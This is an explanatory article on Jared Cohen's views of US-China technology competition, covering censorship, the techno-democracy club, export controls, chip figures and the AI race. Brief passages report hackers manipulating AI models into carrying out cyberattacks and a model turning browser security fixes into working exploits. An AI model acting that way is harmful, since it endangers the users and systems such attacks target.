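# Jared Cohen on US-China technology competition and artificial intelligence

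## Who is Jared Cohen, and what did he say about China in the Google years?

Jared Cohen is an American author, foreign-policy adviser and executive. He is president of global affairs at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and co-heads its geopolitical advisory unit, the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. Much of his writing is about the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced technology. It covers which country makes the best chips, telecom networks and artificial intelligence (AI), whose equipment the rest of the world buys, and how closely the two economies can safely stay connected. One of the main tools in that rivalry is the export control, a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers, or requires a license for it. Cohen's arguments about AI, and about the "geopolitical swing states" that avoid siding fully with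 either power, mostly date from his years at Goldman, but he had already written about the rivalry in three co-written texts while he was a Google executive.

Cohen started out in government, on the State Department's policy planning staff, which does long-range thinking for the secretary of state. He advised Condoleezza Rice and then Hillary Clinton. In September 2010, according to Seth Weintraub's *Jared Cohen starts Google Ideas* (2010), he announced that he was moving to Google to start a unit called Google Ideas. It later became Jigsaw, and Cohen ran it until he joined Goldman Sachs in 2022. His work shifted from the Middle East to Washington and Beijing, and he described the same shift in world politics when CNN asked him, in *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world* (2023), why the bank was opening a geopolitical unit. He said the Middle East had been the center of gravity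 for most of the previous twenty years.

### The New Digital Age

Cohen met Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, in Baghdad in the fall of 2009, and the two wrote Clinton a memo on what they had learned in Iraq. Their later conversations led to *The New Digital Age* (2013), a book of predictions about a world in which nearly everyone is online. Google shares the copyright with Cohen, which is relevant to the book's discussion of China because Google had recently clashed with Chinese censors.

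Schmidt and Cohen's central claim, which has little to do with great powers, was that cheap phones would shift power from states to individuals and make newly connected populations harder for authoritarian governments to control. They granted that governments would find uses for connectivity too, but argued that the structure of the network "truly favors the citizens". They wrote little about AI. They told readers that the book was not about it, and their few mentions of it mostly concern household robots and other conveniences.

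In an extract that The Guardian printed as *Web censorship* (2013), Schmidt and Cohen called China the world's "most active and enthusiastic filterer of information". Beijing blocked whole platforms, including Facebook and Twitter, and a user inside the country could find nothing on the Tiananmen Square protests or the Tibetan rights movement. Schmidt and Cohen seem to have been struck most by how little of this the user would notice, since someone who had never heard of an event would have no reason to think it had happened. Chinese leaders openly defended the policy in a 2010 white paper, whereas Turkey's government, which Schmidt and Cohen classed as a "sheepish" censor, concealed how much it blocked.

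The passages on hacking got most of the attention before publication. Schmidt and Cohen called China the most sophisticated and prolific hacker of foreign companies. According to *China world's most sophisticated hacker*, in Zee News, they argued that American companies and the American government would be at a distinct disadvantage because the United States, with stricter laws and better enforcement, would not take up digital corporate espionage itself. This reasoning matters more than the insult because a 2021 policy report was organized around the same idea, that China gains by playing under looser rules.

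Google had a stake in this. Schmidt and Cohen wrote that the Chinese government had launched cyberattacks on Google and dozens of other American companies. In 2010, Google moved its search service from mainland China to Hong Kong. Schmidt said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2013) that as soon as anything happened in China, Google would get a phone call ordering it to delete the material and tell no one.

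TechRadar's *Eric Schmidt labels China world's most 'prolific and sophisticated hacker'* reports that the book saw Huawei's international growth as extending China's influence. Huawei sells the hardware that carries other countries' phone and internet traffic. Schmidt and Cohen also touched on the Chinese government's alleged involvement with such suppliers, according to Engadget's 2013 summary of the *WSJ* preview. They saw an opening for non-Western firms generally, too. If a group of authoritarian states pooled their censorship and surveillance tools, Western companies would find it embarrassing to do business there, even where the law allowed it, and companies whose shareholders had fewer qualms would take the contracts. Their example was the Egyptian telecom firm Orascom, which owned 75 percent of North Korea's only official mobile network.

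The book's forecast that the internet would split along national lines may be the part that has aged best. Schmidt and Cohen expected states to begin by filtering on their own. Like-minded states would then filter together, which Schmidt and Cohen called collective editing, and smaller countries would join in to please bigger ones or to borrow their skills. A weak democracy might have no choice. Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, could end up blocking Uighur or Tibetan campaigners to avoid angering its neighbors. Next, states would create borders by requiring electronic visas for foreigners who want to use their internet. If China did this, Schmidt and Cohen warned, international business and investigative reporting would suffer badly. The extreme step would be a separate domain name system, the directory that matches web addresses to the numbers computers use. A government with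 its own directory could take its entire population off the global network. None had managed it when the book came out, though Iran was planning a "halal Internet" along roughly these lines.

Schmidt and Cohen pictured a jumble of national internets, divided as much by religion and language as by power politics, rather than a split between an American system and a Chinese one. They did not think the division had to last. A year later, in *The Future of Internet Freedom*, they wrote that it was possible to end repressive internet censorship within a decade, given money, coding skills and easier tools for getting around the filters (Schmidt and Cohen, 2014). China's filters were still in place when that decade ended in 2024.

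Schmidt and Cohen wrote that platforms such as Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple were "even more powerful than most people realize" because almost nothing short of a biological virus spreads as fast, and that this made the people who build and control them powerful too. They predicted that governments would increasingly have to make rules with companies, and even expected official alliances that included both states and corporations. The Iraq trip had confirmed Cohen's view that governments were dangerously behind on technology.

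### Assange's objection

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, found the same closeness between Google and Washington sinister. Schmidt and Cohen had visited him in 2011, while he was under house arrest in England, as part of their research for the book, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Google's Eric Schmidt talks WikiLeaks with founder Julian Assange*. In his review, Assange called the book a "blueprint for technocratic imperialism". Bryan Alexander (2016) quoted the phrase with some sympathy in *Towards the new castle system*, and he too read the book as being very much about America as a superpower.

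Cohen was one of Assange's main examples. In *Google Is Not What It Seems*, an extract from his 2014 book *When Google Met WikiLeaks*, Assange wrote that Cohen's unit appeared to have gone beyond public relations into intervening in foreign affairs "at a level that is normally reserved for states". His best evidence is a phone call WikiLeaks staff made to the State Department, in which they worked their way up to Clinton's senior legal adviser, who promised to call back. The reply instead came half an hour later in an email from Lisa Shields, who had accompanied Schmidt on his visit, asking whether the caller really was WikiLeaks. In Independent Australia's *Julian Assange, Google and the NSA*, Assange concluded that the visit itself had been an unofficial one from the State Department. He also told The Conversation, in *Julian Assange on Google, surveillance and predatory capitalism*, that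 Google had joined the top spenders on lobbying in Washington.

The phone call suggests that somebody in Clinton's circle could contact somebody in Schmidt's directly, but it doesn't show that the State Department sent anyone to see Assange. Schmidt and Cohen had been open about the connection, and described Baghdad and the memo to Clinton in their own introduction. They also wrote there of a "canyon" between people who understand technology and people who handle the world's hardest political problems, and complained that no one had built a bridge. Assange and the two men therefore mostly agree on the facts of the relationship. Assange objected that connecting the two groups turned a private company into an instrument of American power without anyone having voted for it, and Schmidt and Cohen don't really answer that objection in the introduction. By 2020 Cohen was proposing to make the connection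 official.

### A club of techno-democracies

In October 2020 Cohen, still head of Jigsaw, published *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* in Foreign Affairs with Richard Fontaine, who ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At the start of the digital age, they wrote, policymakers had pointed to the "inherently liberalizing effect of the Internet", but autocracies had since caught up, and China was now an American peer. This opening was close to a retraction, though it attributed the earlier view to policymakers rather than to Cohen himself. In their view China had passed the United States in several fields, including facial recognition, 5G mobile networks and commercial drones. The United States kept an advantage in AI and chip production but had fallen behind in forming a strategy for using them.

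In 2013, Cohen described the state as slow and individuals and platforms as the main source of change. Seven years later, while heading a Google unit, he put his name to the statement that "technology is too important to be left to the technologists," which is far from his earlier view of a network that favors citizens.

Cohen and Fontaine wanted a group of "techno-democracies", which they defined as countries with top technology sectors, advanced economies and a commitment to liberal democracy. They called it the "T-12" after the twelve countries they named: the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. The group would have no secretariat or defense pact. They modeled it on the informal meeting of finance ministers that US treasury secretary George Shultz convened in the White House library in 1973, which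 grew into the G-7. Business leaders would take part, and working groups of companies, researchers and civil society would make recommendations to ministers.

Cohen and his co-author considered existing bodies and found each unsuitable. In their view, the G-7 left out important technology countries, while the G-20 included China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. NATO was a military alliance focused primarily on Europe, and the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, with 37 members at the time, was too big and had no track record on technology. Their best evidence that existing bodies were not enough was the fight over Huawei. Washington had banned the company's components from American 5G networks and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that bought them, yet many governments resisted, saying that nobody else sold such a cheap and complete package. Even Canada and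 South Korea were still considering Huawei.

The T-12 would begin by sharing information on supply chains, Chinese 5G, AI safety and intellectual property theft. It would set common standards for technologies such as facial recognition, pool money for projects such as loans to developing countries that wanted trusted 5G equipment, and coordinate its members' export controls on surveillance tools. More ambitious measures would come later: joint export controls on chip-making equipment, a consortium to move chip production out of China, a digital currency that protects the dollar's role, and a shared doctrine for responding to cyberattacks.

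The membership list suits the early items better than the later ones. Chip-making equipment is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that so few firms or countries can perform that they can block everyone else. Cohen and Fontaine wrote that China wanted to cut the share of the chip market that American, Dutch and Japanese firms control. Yet the twelve members do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Both are only candidates for a later expansion to around twenty.

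The authors conceded that China and Russia would probably treat the group as a threat, but thought it would be far worse for democracies not to cooperate. In *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), Graham Webster and Justin Sherman raised a more basic objection, one that Schmidt and Cohen might have made themselves in 2013. Webster and Sherman argued that retreating into clubs of techno-democracies or techno-autocracies means giving up on a global internet even though people and their technologies remain "stubbornly interconnected".

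Fontaine's think tank, CNAS, compared the idea with a different alternative, techno-nationalism, which means treating a country's own technology industry as a source of national power that the state should protect and promote. *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021) describes governments turning to techno-nationalism by bringing factories home and trying to become self-sufficient in chips and critical minerals. An alliance looks like the more open option by comparison. I suspect we can't tell from the T-12 proposal itself which comparison is fair.

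 It depends on what governments would do without the group, and Cohen and Fontaine assumed that the answer was every country for itself.

### The China Strategy Group and "bifurcation"

By then Cohen had also joined the China Strategy Group, which Schmidt put together in July 2020 to work out technology policy toward China. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) describes its purpose as informing the Biden administration. The group's report, "Asymmetric Competition", became public in January 2021, when Axios obtained a copy and published *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021). The 15 participants included Schmidt, Cohen, Fontaine, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. All of them wrote in a private capacity. Cohen put his name to the report, but it was a group text and he did not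 necessarily write any particular line.

"Asymmetric" here means that the two sides compete under different rules. China, the group wrote, gains from stealing foreign companies' secrets, from watching people in ways a liberal state would not allow, and from "a blurry line between its public and private sector". The first item is the complaint about hacking from *The New Digital Age*, now widened to cover a whole political and economic system. (Assange would have had something to say about the last one.)

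From this the group drew its most quoted conclusion, that "some degree of disentangling is both inevitable and preferable". It called the result bifurcation, meaning a split of world technology into a US-led and a China-led system. The group argued that the split was inevitable because trends in both countries, and many of the tools available to Washington, pushed toward it. It was preferable because the alternative, in Axios's summary, was a world in which China's undemocratic norms had "won". But if American policy tools were helping to drive the split, then it was "inevitable" partly because the United States was going to choose it. In 2013 Schmidt and Cohen had treated a divided internet mainly as the work of censors, but this group, which included both of them, wanted democracies to do some of the dividing.

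The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* noted that the group avoided the word "decoupling". Decoupling means cutting economic and technological ties between two countries, either entirely or in certain sectors, and Donald Trump's trade war had made the term familiar. The United States also benefited greatly from its ties with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) later pointed out that China's technology sector supplied skilled labor and revenue that helped sustain American research, while also powering Beijing's military build-up. The group's position was closer to what politicians began calling "de-risking" in 2023, which means reducing dependence on a rival for sensitive goods while keeping most other trade.

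To separate sensitive technologies from the rest, the group proposed asking whether a technology is a chokepoint or poses a direct threat to national security. Gene editing and next-generation chips qualified as sensitive, according to the South China Morning Post. The group rated internet platforms on two scales, strategic importance and commercial value. Search engines, social networks, app stores and messaging apps scored high on both. Video games and online shopping earn a great deal of money but matter less strategically.

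The group gave fairly restrained advice, saying Washington should ban a Chinese platform only as a last resort, since Beijing could retaliate in ways that only hurt American interests. Washington could instead accept some dependence on a platform that met certain requirements, negotiate concessions from the Chinese government, or use technical measures to reduce the risk. This advice implicitly criticized the outgoing administration, whose policies the group said had done little to stop the erosion of America's technological lead.

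Most of the other measures concerned the United States and its allies. The group wanted a national center for analyzing and forecasting technology, a reorganized executive branch, better scientific education, and fewer immigration bottlenecks so that skilled foreigners would stay. It also wanted supply chains to run through allied countries. It adopted Cohen and Fontaine's proposal, made three months earlier, for the T-12, and added an International Technology Finance Corporation and "multilateral trust zones", areas in which countries could safely integrate their technology. The group acknowledged that some of these aims conflict, because the open, risk-tolerant laboratories that produce new ideas are also easier to spy on.

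Jing Vivian Zhan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that China would need to respond by investing more in science and attracting talent from abroad. Wang Yong of Peking University said that four years of American policy had shown the United States to be "a very unreliable supplier", and that China therefore had to develop its own strength. The group had called this push toward separation inevitable, and American restrictions were one of its causes.

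## How does he describe the AI contest between the United States and China?

The texts Cohen co-wrote at Google listed AI alongside 5G, drones and chips. AI moved to the center of his work after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the year he joined Goldman Sachs. In 2023 the bank published *The generative world order*, which he wrote with George Lee, his co-head at the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. TIME published *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* under his name alone in February 2026. He put the United States ahead both times, but in 2023 he and Lee described mostly one contest, over language models, and by 2026 he thought there were several.

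### The "inter-AI years"

Cohen and Lee called the period after ChatGPT's release the "inter-AI years". They argued that governments and companies could still change their approach to AI fairly easily, but for a few years at most. After that, countries would have formed blocs, developers would have built particular norms and standards into the technology, and changing course would be harder. They called the arrangement that would emerge the "generative world order".

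They also argued that leaders everywhere had started at the same moment, which had not happened with the printing press or the internet. Cohen repeated the point at a session of Concordia, which holds conferences for government and business leaders. According to Concordia's *The AI Tipping Point*, he said ChatGPT's arrival was "simultaneous without parity". Everyone found out at once, but some countries had far more chips, talent and money to respond with.

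This account simplifies the history a little, because China is the big exception. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Goldman Sachs' own analysts said in *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) that China had "missed out" on the boom that followed, and that chatbots did not really spread in the country until the Chinese company DeepSeek released one in January 2025. Chinese officials were already drafting rules for generative AI in April 2023, but ordinary users and businesses came to it about two years late.

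Cohen and Lee described the United States and China as each other's main collaborators in AI as well as main competitors. According to a Stanford University count they cited, joint AI research between the two countries quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. They conceded that the rate had slowed significantly since then and would probably keep slowing. That growth came before ChatGPT and before Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

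They assessed who was ahead separately for older kinds of AI and for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. China had matched or passed the United States in many of the older fields, but nearly all the new work on generative AI was American. China faced an "uphill battle" in training language models, "for now". It had trouble getting the best chips, and its own censorship created further difficulties.

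Their censorship argument depends on the fact that a language model writes a new answer each time, so censors can't list the answers in advance and block them as they would existing web pages. Beijing's draft rules of April 2023 nevertheless required AI output to "embody the Core Socialist Values". Cohen and Lee wrote that American developers worry that a model will produce something false, while Chinese officials worry about output that may be true but contradicts the official position. They expected Chinese developers to train on smaller and more restricted collections of text, to spend more effort on policing answers, and to face rules that discourage new companies. Ten years earlier, Schmidt and Cohen had been struck by how smoothly Chinese filtering worked, but Cohen now thought it would put China at some disadvantage.

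Censorship may well have held back Chinese AI, since there is no uncensored Chinese industry to compare it with. Even so, Chinese models have remained competitive, and by late 2026 the best were only months behind American ones. Cohen did not repeat the argument about censorship in TIME, where he mentioned political control only as a reason Beijing puts so much effort into applying AI.

Cohen and Lee acknowledged that they could be wrong about China. They pointed to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, whose Chinese-made processor showed that the country could still make progress under American restrictions, and they thought someone might invent models that needed fewer advanced chips. They also left open whether AI would "scale up", with a few rich companies building ever larger models, or "scale down" toward cheaper models from many providers.

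### Several races at once

DeepSeek's success made that last question urgent. It also started a long argument about whether the United States or China would win "the AI race". In TIME, Cohen complained that asking who would win "may simplify more than it clarifies". He thought there were multiple races.

One is between open and closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Cohen calls such models "open-source", as many people do, although the usual definition of open source also requires information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the required information. The leading American models are mostly closed. China's are mostly open, so they can spread quickly and cheaply and are attractive to poorer countries. Cohen thought that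 American companies were better at making money from AI but that open models might be closing the gap in performance.

He drew a second contrast between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as capacities beyond human knowledge and cognition, and diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy. He wrote that the top American labs were pursuing AGI, while China was giving priority to diffusion in driverless cars, consumer apps and robots. But he added that Beijing was also pursuing AGI, and that American businesses, schools and hospitals were adopting AI as the models improved, so he was probably describing a difference of emphasis. The distinction is still useful, because a country could build the best model in the world and lose most foreign customers to a cheaper one.

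Cohen described the overall result with a phrase from Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor and former Pentagon official, who had called it "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". This means that two countries are far ahead of everyone else but are strong in different things. A few months earlier, Kahl and Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment had counted five races in their podcast conversation, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025): reaching the frontier, using AI throughout the economy, supplying it to other countries, adopting it in national security agencies, and a "race to the bottom", which Kahl thought the two countries should probably avoid.

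Kahl was gloomier than Cohen. He put the United States ahead at the frontier, but said that in almost every other race the two countries were much closer or China was "eating our lunch". Cohen judged that the United States led overall, "especially in terms of chips, models, and sales", and his essay doesn't include a race to the bottom. He argued that the races are different contests and that leadership in them will often be "partial and temporary", and he advised democracies to compete in all of them. He didn't rank the races, so his essay doesn't help a government with limited money choose among them.

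### The numbers behind the American lead

Cohen supported his judgment with figures for chips and money. He wrote that China makes just 3 percent as many leading-edge AI chips as the United States, and linked to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The report estimated China's output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026, so Cohen's figure, if anything, slightly overstated China's output by the time he used it. The term "American production" needs some care because, as Cohen noted in the same essay, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the top chips that the American company Nvidia designs.

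His other chip figure, that the best American AI chips are five times more powerful than China's, comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire compared the best Nvidia and Huawei chips on total processing performance, a measure of calculating power, and forecast that the gap would reach seventeen times by late 2027. Comparing single chips can mislead, because a company can wire many weaker ones together, so McGuire also multiplied the power of each chip by the number produced. On his middle assumptions, Huawei makes less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027. He was arguing for keeping export controls, but even when he doubled Huawei's assumed output, it was only about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025.

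All these figures count what China makes, but China uses much more. Kahl estimated that about 15 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power is in China, while 75 percent is in the United States or in the hands of American cloud companies. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that China produces only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia. He added that smuggling and remote access to chips abroad bring its effective share closer to 40 percent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan's 40 percent was a rough figure, but if it is anywhere near right, Cohen's 3 percent is a fair measure of Chinese factory output that greatly understates the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

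Cohen cited a spending forecast from analysts at Goldman, his employer. He wrote that they expected Chinese internet firms to invest $70 billion to support AI "next year", only 15 to 20 percent of the American forecast. The analysts were comparing the Chinese firms with the American "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Those percentages would put the American total between $350 billion and about $467 billion. The analysts published the forecast in November 2025, so "next year" meant 2026, although a reader of TIME in February 2026 would naturally have taken it to mean 2027.

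That figure was already too low when Cohen's essay came out. In mid-December, Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) gave Wall Street's average forecast for the hyperscalers as $527 billion. By August the average forecast had reached $794 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). $70 billion is about 9 percent of the August forecast.

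The $794 billion figure is the closest match to the comparison Cohen used, but it does not measure American AI investment. It includes everything the hyperscalers spend on buildings and equipment worldwide, whether or not it is for AI, and it leaves out private companies. Goldman's economists adjusted for these differences and estimated that all companies would invest $581 billion in AI inside the United States in 2026, and about $1 trillion worldwide.

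Forecasts of Chinese spending have changed less. KrASIA's *Alibaba, Tencent ramp up AI spending* reports a later Goldman projection that four big Chinese firms will invest $84 billion in AI infrastructure in 2027, about a tenth of what the American hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. Cohen's spending figures therefore understated the American lead.

### Have newer chips left China further behind?

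Cohen made one testable prediction in the TIME essay. He thought some of China's apparent strength was temporary, because American labs were still waiting for large numbers of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips to replace the older Hopper generation. With the new chips, the labs could train bigger models, and "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power and data, would "reassert themselves". He expected most of the gains to go to Western labs, "potentially leaving China further behind".

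The best open models, those with downloadable weights, are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to score as well on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

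It had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Even if neither side's scores change, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A single reading therefore depends heavily on release dates, and it is safer to compare models on the day they came out. By that standard, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Raschka doesn't give the figure for early 2026, which would settle the matter.

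Other measures don't supply the missing evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier figure of three. That is a small move in the direction Cohen expected, but both figures are averages over a period. On September 1, according to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch's index was five points, below the average of eight. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June snapshot by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used a method much like Raschka's and found lags of roughly two to three and a half months, down from nearly ten in December 2024.

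The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka warned that labs may reach a given score with internal models well before they release anything. All of this suggests that the usual indexes somewhat understate how far behind open models are, but it doesn't show whether the gap has grown since February.

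Expert judgment is no more helpful. Kahl guessed in November 2025 that the American lead was about six months, and Sullivan also estimated about six months in October 2026.

There is some support for Cohen's reasoning about chips. The investor Tunguz credits the first models trained on Blackwell chips, along with better designs, for a step change in closed models in 2026. Chinese developers then made up a good part of the difference. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, scored 55 on one widely used index, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new chips may have opened a gap that closed within the year, but without an early-2026 score on the same index, the evidence doesn't settle whether Cohen is right. China's access to chips was also changing, since Washington had approved sales of the H200, a powerful Hopper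 chip, to China in December 2025. There is no sign so far of China falling dramatically behind.

### Dangers and global rules

In 2023 Cohen and Lee sorted worries about AI into three groups. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, misinformation or weapons. It could behave unpredictably or unfairly, and its inner workings are hard to inspect. Some experts also feared an "intelligence explosion" that produced an AI with aims hostile to human values. Cohen and Lee did not say how likely they thought this was.

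They wrote that comprehensive global governance of AI was probably "unrealistic" because too many companies and governments were involved, the technology spread too easily, and the incentive to get ahead of rivals was too strong. They thought a pause in development was even less likely. Cohen was blunter at Concordia. According to the session summary, he considered global multilateral regulation "impossible" because national approaches diverge too much and more and more non-state groups have the technology.

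Cohen and Lee also rejected the comparison with nuclear arms control, because governments built the bomb while companies lead in AI, and because anyone can buy AI cheaply. They added that arms control had disappointed its supporters, since the world had three nuclear powers when the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 and probably has nine today. But an increase of six in 66 years is slow, given how many governments could have built the weapon, and a supporter of arms control might cite the same numbers.

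They preferred cooperation among like-minded countries. They thought the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI was the most promising effort under way, and revived Cohen's idea for a T-12 club of techno-democracies. They also liked a proposal for an AI version of the UN's climate panel, which would regularly assess the risks but have no regulatory role.

Cohen and Lee's argument is stronger against a single set of global rules than against a limited agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would not need 190 governments to agree. They themselves praised the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where both governments joined a declaration on AI risks.

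In the TIME essay, Cohen treated the dangers of AI mainly as national security problems. He mentioned AI in warfare, non-American models that write insecure code, and hackers who had manipulated models into carrying out cyberattacks. He did not discuss cooperating with China on safety.

Others made that case in 2026, independently of Cohen. Gina Raimondo, who oversaw chip controls on China as Biden's commerce secretary, argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that the United States should "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with China on the risks. Two weeks later she told a forum in New Delhi that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone and that countries needed common standards, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026). Sullivan, more cautious about timing, did not think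 China was ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier development, but he expected that the two governments would eventually have to negotiate. He worried that each side would otherwise skip safety measures for fear of losing.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman questioned how much there was to lose. He told the Harvard Gazette in Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that he doesn't think the race has a finish line. He compared the leading labs to carmakers raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. He thinks having the very best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage and who gets rich from AI shares, but most other users can manage with a much weaker one. Even in cybersecurity, a model that is some months old can do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, a Chinese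 model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

Furman doubted the idea Cohen and Lee started with, that early choices would be hard to reverse. A lead of a few months could matter for decades if customers and whole countries get stuck with whatever they adopt first. That happened with social networks, where people had to join the one their friends used. Furman pointed out that switching chatbots is still fairly easy, and he expected the United States and China to keep copying each other's discoveries.

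## What does he say about export controls, decoupling and the role of companies?

The American lead in chips is partly the result of policy. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of high-end chips and the technology for making them, and on October 17, 2023, it tightened the rules. Cohen has said that the controls hurt China but did not stop its progress, in his 2023 paper on AI with Lee, in a 2024 podcast and in his TIME essay. He has said much less about whether Washington should tighten or loosen the controls.

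### "Small yard, high fence"

Cohen and Lee summed up the strategy with a phrase from the Biden years, "small yard, high fence". It means placing strict rules on a limited set of technologies that matter for national security while allowing trade in everything else to continue.

The export controls were hard to put in place because chip supply chains run through many countries. The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, to restrict sales too. The Dutch controls took effect about eight months after the government announced them. Chinese companies used the time to stock up, according to a congressional commission that Cohen and Lee quoted.

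Cohen and Lee's main evidence that the controls had an effect was that American chip exports to China fell by 51 percent, from $6.4 billion in the first eight months of 2022 to $3.1 billion in the same months of 2023. They called the results clear, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all chips, not only those for AI, and 2023 was a poor year for chip sales worldwide. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so they can also reach China without appearing in American export statistics. The main weakness is that the figure measures American companies' lost sales, and we can learn little from it about how well Chinese developers managed without the chips.

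The main evidence on the other side was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which ran on a Chinese-made 7-nanometer processor. (The number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more tightly packed circuits.) The state-owned chipmaker SMIC and a Huawei subsidiary had produced the processor using foreign equipment already in China. Cohen and Lee thought this exposed "the shortfalls of existing export controls" and said the two companies could now make hardware comparable to Nvidia's A100, an AI chip. This compares manufacturing methods, since a phone processor can't do an A100's job. But Cohen and Lee doubted that China could make such chips in large numbers, at a reasonable cost and without more imports. They put the processor two generations behind the world's most advanced chips.

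That estimate has held up fairly well. In January 2026 Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Biden's Commerce Department, still thought China was "a couple of generations behind", according to Covington's *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026). He credited the limits on chipmaking tools. Estevez was defending his own policy, but McGuire's estimates of Huawei's output are consistent with his assessment.

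Cohen was more interested in how China might do without the chips. In *How AI could impact geopolitics*, a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in November 2024, he said export controls had left China short of the processors it needed for large language models. But he added that "necessity drives innovation" and that Chinese developers were attempting an "efficiency renaissance" to get more out of less computing power and energy. He called it an impressive research story but left open what would come of it. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model two months later showed that this research was worth watching.

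In February 2026 he wrote in TIME that the restrictions had "to this point constrained Beijing's AI industry", but that China had "also overcome multiple chokepoints". He didn't say which ones. The most likely example from his earlier work is the 7-nanometer chip, but China made it with foreign machines it already owned, which is closer to getting around a chokepoint than removing it.

### Should Washington tighten or loosen them?

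Cohen doesn't answer this in the TIME essay or the podcast, and his 2023 discussion with Lee describes the controls without recommending a change. He was more willing to give advice while at Google, when he and Fontaine called for joint export controls and he signed the report favoring some "bifurcation".

His assessment could support tighter controls if they have constrained China, or looser ones if they have taught Chinese companies to do without American chips. The choice depends largely on how quickly AI will advance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that export controls have to be weighed against other interests, such as keeping American companies dominant in world markets. On that view, a temporary shortage of chips in China is worth much more if AI far beyond human ability is about to arrive than if the contest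 will last for decades. Cohen expects no single moment of victory, which favors protecting sales, but he also expects more computing power to produce better models, which favors keeping the best chips out of China.

In the 2024 podcast he predicted that each administration would be "tougher than the previous" one on China, and said that both parties now liked both tariffs and export controls. On chips, the prediction was wrong, or at least far too simple. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed the ban in July. In December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Sullivan's reaction, quoted by Brookings, was "This decision is nuts." Biden had aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* called the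 reversal very significant.

In January 2026, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*, the United States shifted to case-by-case licensing for certain advanced AI chips, then put a 25 percent tariff on some of them. Around the same time, the White House licensed TSMC to ship American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. Members of Congress were also looking at a gap in the rules, which restrict shipments of chips but not Chinese companies' use of the same chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that all this sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve. In April, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a House committee advanced a group of export control bills. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify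 that AI chips stay where they are supposed to be.

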